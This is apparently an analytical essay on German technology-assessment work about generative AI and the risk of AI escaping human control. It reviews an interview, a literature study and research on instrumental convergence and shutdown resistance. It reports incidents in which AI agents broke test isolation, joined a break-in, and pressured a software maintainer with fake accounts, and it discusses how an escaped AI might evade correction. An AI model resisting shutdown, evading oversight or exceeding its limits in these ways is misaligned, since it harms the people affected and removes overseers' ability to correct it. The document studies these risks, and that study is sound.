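Researchers constantly fear that they have overlooked something, and AI is supposed to help by going through the mass of publications for them. Eppler and Heil's best argument against this, which is separate from the seven causes, is that more information often adds little to understanding. Understanding comes from close reading, summarising and writing. Neither a machine nor a brilliant human assistant can do that understanding for someone else, so better models don't weaken the argument. It leaves open how much researchers have to read themselves, since nobody has ever read everything.

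Others in the field have written practical rules for using generative AI. *Generative AI in Policy-Oriented Technology Assessment* (Jahnel, Nentwich and colleagues, 2025) covers uses, quality criteria and guidelines for advising parliaments. The Bundestag's technology assessment office, TAB, then issued its own *Guidelines for the use of generative AI at TAB* (2025), which apply to its studies from planning to publication.

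In 2026 Heil leads a project, funded by the federal research ministry, on how generative AI is changing the production of knowledge. Jahnel coordinates it, and Eppler, Ackerl, Angelina Sophie Dähms and Felix Gnisa are members. According to ITAS's *How is generative AI changing knowledge production?*, the team focuses mainly on problem-oriented research, where language models are starting to supplement or replace the traditional ways of reviewing and combining literature. A related ITAS project, *Generative AI and changing human behavior*, examines how such systems influence individuals. It is part of the continuation of a larger project on the systemic and existential risks of AI.

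## Could AI escape human control?

Heil's project on uncontrollable AI examined a question similar to the one he had dismissed in 2019. The project's main publication so far concludes that fears of losing control deserve little priority, but its evidence doesn't support so firm a conclusion.

### The project and its sister

The project "Uncontrollable artificial intelligence: An existential risk?" ran from 2024 to 2025 with funding from the federal research ministry. According to ITAS's *Uncontrollable artificial intelligence*, Heil led it, Jahnel coordinated it, and Ackerl and Bareis were the other members. They planned to start with a literature study and then run a Delphi survey, in which experts answer several rounds of questions and see the group's answers between rounds. Finally, the team would interview experts to check the results and relate them to Germany.

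The literature study has appeared, but ITAS's publication list for the project, as of July 2026, contains no survey results and doesn't show whether the team carried out the survey. Meanwhile, another group has surveyed 272 experts, who rated 24 AI risks over three rounds in late 2025 (Saeri et al., 2026, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*). The experts estimated how likely and how severe each harm was, who was most vulnerable and who was responsible. A German survey could still add something if it asked experts why they disagree about losing control of AI.

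Carsten Orwat leads the sister project on systemic risks, which come from interactions across a whole system rather than from one faulty part. According to ITAS's call for an outside assessment, *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, several companies whose chatbots disrupt one another can switch them off without much harm, but similar trouble among AI agents that run a power grid could cause a blackout.

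That assessment, *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), came out in December 2025 and describes two scenarios. In an electricity market, trading agents may follow one another and make prices swing, or keep prices high without agreeing to. In a welfare system, interacting agents may end up scoring citizens although nobody decided to introduce a score.

In *Does the focus on the existential risks of AI detract from attention...?*, a 2026 conference paper, Orwat, Staab and Gazos do not treat systemic and existential risks as competing concerns. They think that research on systemic risks could also help explain existential ones, for instance where failures spread from one infrastructure to the next. They leave open whether this applies to democracy and fundamental rights, which may erode slowly instead of collapsing. They also criticise the EU's AI Act for treating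 systemic risks as something that individual providers or users cause.

### The interview with Karl von Wendt

In March 2024 the journal *TATuP* published Heil's interview with Karl von Wendt, who earned a doctorate on AI in 1988, founded several start-ups and writes novels under the name Karl Olsberg. Heil speaks as the interviewer, so what he says isn't necessarily his own opinion. He mentions that Elon Musk sees AI as an existential threat, that the AI researcher Yann LeCun considers this wild speculation, and that the columnist Sascha Lobo suspects companies of distracting from present risks. Heil doesn't side with any of them. He also asks von Wendt whether Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, in which an AI resists control so that it can go on making paperclips, belongs to science fiction.

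A few remarks are clearly his own. When von Wendt complains that Germany hardly takes the risks seriously, Heil objects that technology assessors, the German Ethics Council and campaign groups have studied AI risks intensively. He concedes that uncontrollable AI gets less attention, and says technology assessment avoids concrete statements about the more distant future. He also agrees completely that greed often defeats reason, and jokes that this is probably the only real constant in human nature. His description of a loss of control as still very speculative is part of a question, but it fits what he later published.

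Von Wendt calls an AI uncontrollable if it makes decisions by itself and can get around everything people do to correct or stop it. It might be able to do this because it is cleverer than they are, or because it has spread through computer networks like a virus. An AI could be dangerous without matching humans at everything if it planned well and was very good at manipulating people.

He explains the problem by comparing AI to a hired builder. The client can't describe the house perfectly, the builder wants to do as little as possible for the money, and defects may not show for years. He argues that these problems are worse with AI because we understand it less well than we understand people, and we can't sue it. An AI that plans ahead also has a reason to resist correction, since it can't reach its goal if someone switches it off or changes the goal. If people leave something they value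 out of the goal, the AI may sacrifice it, for example by building so many data centres that it overheats the planet.

This argument is serious, and it doesn't depend on the machine being conscious or malicious. Its weak point is the step from a conflict of interest to a catastrophe. Clients and builders often have conflicting interests, and the usual result is a repairable fault, such as a leaking roof. Von Wendt must also assume that an AI could become too powerful for anyone to repair the damage. He gives reasons to fear this, but they don't show that it is as likely as he thinks. On the other hand, his reservation in 2024 that systems like GPT-4 did not yet pursue long-term plans is much weaker in late 2026, when companies use AI agents for long tasks.

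Von Wendt wanted companies to stop developing general AI until they understood how to control it, and to invest in specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. He also called for research into the necessary and sufficient conditions for losing control of AI. A year later, ITAS offered to fund similar research.

### The tender for an expert assessment

ITAS offered up to €70,000 for an assessment of the technical conditions for existential risk from AI, with Heil as the contact. In its call for proposals, *Existential risk of AI*, ITAS told applicants to concentrate on which conditions the feared scenarios would require and how far those conditions were already met. Applicants had to separate verified knowledge from well-founded assumptions and conjecture.

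ITAS asked the experts to list the abilities that supposedly make AI dangerous, find out which ones current systems have, and compare ways of testing for them. It also asked whether testing single abilities makes sense at all. An AI that writes good code may be harmless until it also has internet access and a reason to avoid its supervisors. Finally, ITAS asked which outside conditions, such as access to resources, a loss of control would require, and whether the proposed technical safeguards are feasible.

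These are good questions, but the five months from May to September 2025 were a short time to answer them. The introduction is less careful, describing the AI in these scenarios as "potentially misanthropic" even though Bostrom's paperclip maker doesn't hate people. ITAS expected the authors to publish the assessment soon after it had accepted the text, but the project's publication list did not include the assessment as of July 2026.

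### Is instrumental convergence an assumption or a conclusion?

Part of the tender dealt with instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with almost any goal will seek self-preservation and resources because these help them achieve it. ITAS asked whether the thesis is an assumption, a conclusion that necessarily follows from the structure of advanced AI, or something else.

The answer depends on how the thesis is worded. ITAS ascribes such intermediate goals to "all intelligent agents", so a single agent that didn't develop them would refute the thesis. Bostrom, in the passage that *The Veto Variable* (2026) quotes, more cautiously expects "many" agents to pursue them, across a wide range of goals and situations.

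In this weaker form, the thesis holds only under certain conditions. Suppose an AI has a 90% chance of reaching its goal if it keeps running and a 10% chance if people switch it off. If resistance works half the time, resisting raises its chance from 10% to 50%, whatever the goal is. If resistance works only one time in twenty, the chance rises to just 14%, and even a small penalty for trying could make it pointless. The AI also has to plan in this way, understand that people can switch it off, and have no stronger aim that rules out resistance. Engineers can influence all of these conditions, so intelligence alone does not determine whether an AI will resist.

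Recent work reaches similar conclusions. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) notes that a general tendency towards self-preservation isn't enough to predict catastrophe, because it doesn't establish that agents would resist shutdown in the particular situations where resistance would be catastrophic. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) concludes that no leading defence of the instrumental convergence thesis establishes the strong form that the argument for existential risk requires. The philosopher Gallow, whom *The Veto Variable* also discusses, argues that randomly chosen desires would only bias an agent towards certain choices. A bias can still matter a great deal if companies run millions of agents.

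Researchers can also look for such behaviour. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) tests versions of the language model OLMo-3 from different points in its training on six tasks. These cover evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to share people's aims, and deception. The test scores the model's stated reasoning, which may not match how it would act.

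### "AI going rogue?"

The team's literature study, *AI going rogue?*, appeared in early 2026. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) state that the first two contributed equally. As third author, Heil shares responsibility for the conclusions but may not have done most of the work. The study's approach resembles vision assessment in that it examines the assumptions behind stories about uncontrollable AI.

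On 27 September 2024 they searched the academic databases Scopus and Web of Science for texts that combined AI with phrases such as "existential risk" or "human extinction", or that mentioned rogue or uncontrollable AI. The search produced 233 hits, including 45 duplicates. They checked the remaining 188 and kept 110, then excluded another 29 during closer reading, which left 81. At least two of the three authors read each of these.

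They asked how the papers define AI, connect it with existential risk, and deal with time and probability. They also asked which material, institutional, economic and social conditions the papers discuss.

On definitions, they found that many papers measure AI against humans and treat success in games or benchmarks (standard tests) as a sign of general ability. A considerable proportion invoke consciousness, sentience or autonomy. One author expects AI to develop motives once it becomes aware of its own mortality. Such papers often move from AI to "artificial general intelligence" without defining the term or explaining how one would lead to the other.

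Papers on this question often give numbers for timing and probability. One argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest. Another suggests that a certain type of AI system could reduce the risk of catastrophe to about 0.05%. Bareis and colleagues object that such figures lend authority to guesses because they look precise and objective.

They found almost nothing on background conditions. Most papers describe an AI that grows more capable by itself, without considering the chips, electricity, investors and laws this depends on. There are a few exceptions. The philosopher David Thorstad points to physical limits on shrinking transistors and to falling research productivity. Another author, Leggett, compares uncontrollable AI to an economy of corporations that already manipulates people for profit. *AI going rogue?* (2026), a summary from Human-IST, Bareis's research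 institute in Fribourg, describes this scarcity as a "complete lack of interdisciplinarity", which is more than the paper shows.

The authors turn their criticisms into a checklist for readers of such predictions. Its main questions are:

- Do the writers infer general ability from games and benchmarks?
- Do they rely on consciousness or similar traits, or switch from AI to general AI along the way?
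- Do they treat the future as something they can calculate?
- Do they discuss ownership, infrastructure, money and regulation?
- Do they or their employers gain from the attention?

They conclude that these futures are "wishful worries" rather than plausible developments that politicians should prioritize. The phrase comes from David Brock, who used it for problems that would be nice to have, compared with the real miseries of the present.

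### Does the conclusion hold?

The sample is a poor basis for such a general conclusion. Much technical research on AI safety appears as preprints, company reports or evaluators' studies, which the search left out. The search could also miss a paper on AI systems that deceive their supervisors if the paper used none of the chosen phrases. Bareis and colleagues concede that the databases don't cover every publication or, it seems, every scientific view, but they raise this mainly because critics of existential risk seem to publish elsewhere. The same gap also excludes much of the best evidence for existential risk.

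They chose indexed articles because they expected rigorous argument there, but did not find it. This may reflect what the databases contain more than how serious the risk is. It is also hard to tell how common the faults are, because they write "many", "a considerable proportion" and "almost no" without giving counts. They have published the list of papers, so others could count.

Even a perfect sample of bad arguments would not show that the risk is small. If residents give foolish reasons for thinking that a bridge will collapse, an engineer still has to inspect it. Bareis and colleagues examined what people write about AI and did not test any AI system. They say that nobody can prove or disprove these futures. Their best reply is that attention is limited and that those who predict disaster have to make their case. That is reasonable, but giving a danger low priority also involves estimating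 how likely it is, even if nobody writes down a number.

Their objections also don't fit every version of the argument. Von Wendt had already given Heil one that requires neither consciousness nor human-like general intelligence. Bareis and colleagues treat longtermism, the view that the far future matters enormously, as background to much of the debate, but von Wendt's version doesn't depend on it. He feared a critical phase within the decade, and people alive today have an interest in surviving it.

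The political part of the paper claims, without a citation, that the close ties between the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen and Vice President JD Vance helped to move the existential risk agenda to the centre of US policy. This is wrong about at least Andreessen and Vance, who both opposed that agenda. In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen called the idea that AI would decide to kill humanity a category error. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The mistake matters because the paper often explains talk of existential risk by the interests of powerful people in technology, and some of the most powerful have an interest in dismissing it.

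Events have also weakened the argument based on slowing growth. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that better algorithms have contributed most to the recent growth in AI capabilities. Limits on transistors therefore don't translate directly into limits on AI. Thorstad disputed a narrower claim, that machines will keep improving explosively until they far exceed humans, and Kaplan's post doesn't establish that. Kaplan also considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, which supports the authors' demand to take hardware into account.

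The search was more than a year old when the paper appeared, and evidence of AI agents breaking out of their limits has since become much stronger. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents meant to be isolated from one another during a test had communicated anyway, and that many had joined a break-in at another company. In October the UK AI Security Institute described a test in which an Anthropic model attacked a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer.

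Neither incident came close to threatening humanity. In METR's case, the agents mainly seemed to be trying to find out how the test was scored, which is an intermediate goal, not a drive to survive. Still, the incidents show that AI agents, conscious or not, can defeat some of the restrictions people place on them, so it is no longer fair to treat loss of control as a purely literary theme.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews the available tests and also rates the plausibility of loss of control as weak, but it interprets this rating more carefully. It attributes the rating to immature tests and warns against concluding that the risk is low. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the resulting difficulty an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may act too early on poor evidence or wait for conclusive data until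 it is too late. Technology assessors should find this familiar, because it is close to the problem Collingridge described in 1980.

### What remains useful

The demand to state material and political conditions still holds despite all these objections. Anyone who predicts that an AI will escape should be able to say which computers it would run on, who would pay for the electricity, and why nobody would disconnect it. Von Wendt meets part of this demand well by explaining why competing companies might neglect safety, but he says much less about how an escaped system would keep getting computing power.

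Such questions also lead to practical precautions. People chose to run the British test with internet access switched on and some safeguards switched off, and they can choose differently. If an escaped AI would need rented data centres, governments could require their operators to check who is renting. The authors wanted to shift attention from the worst possible outcome to the conditions under which people build and use AI. People can also do most to prevent that outcome by changing those conditions.
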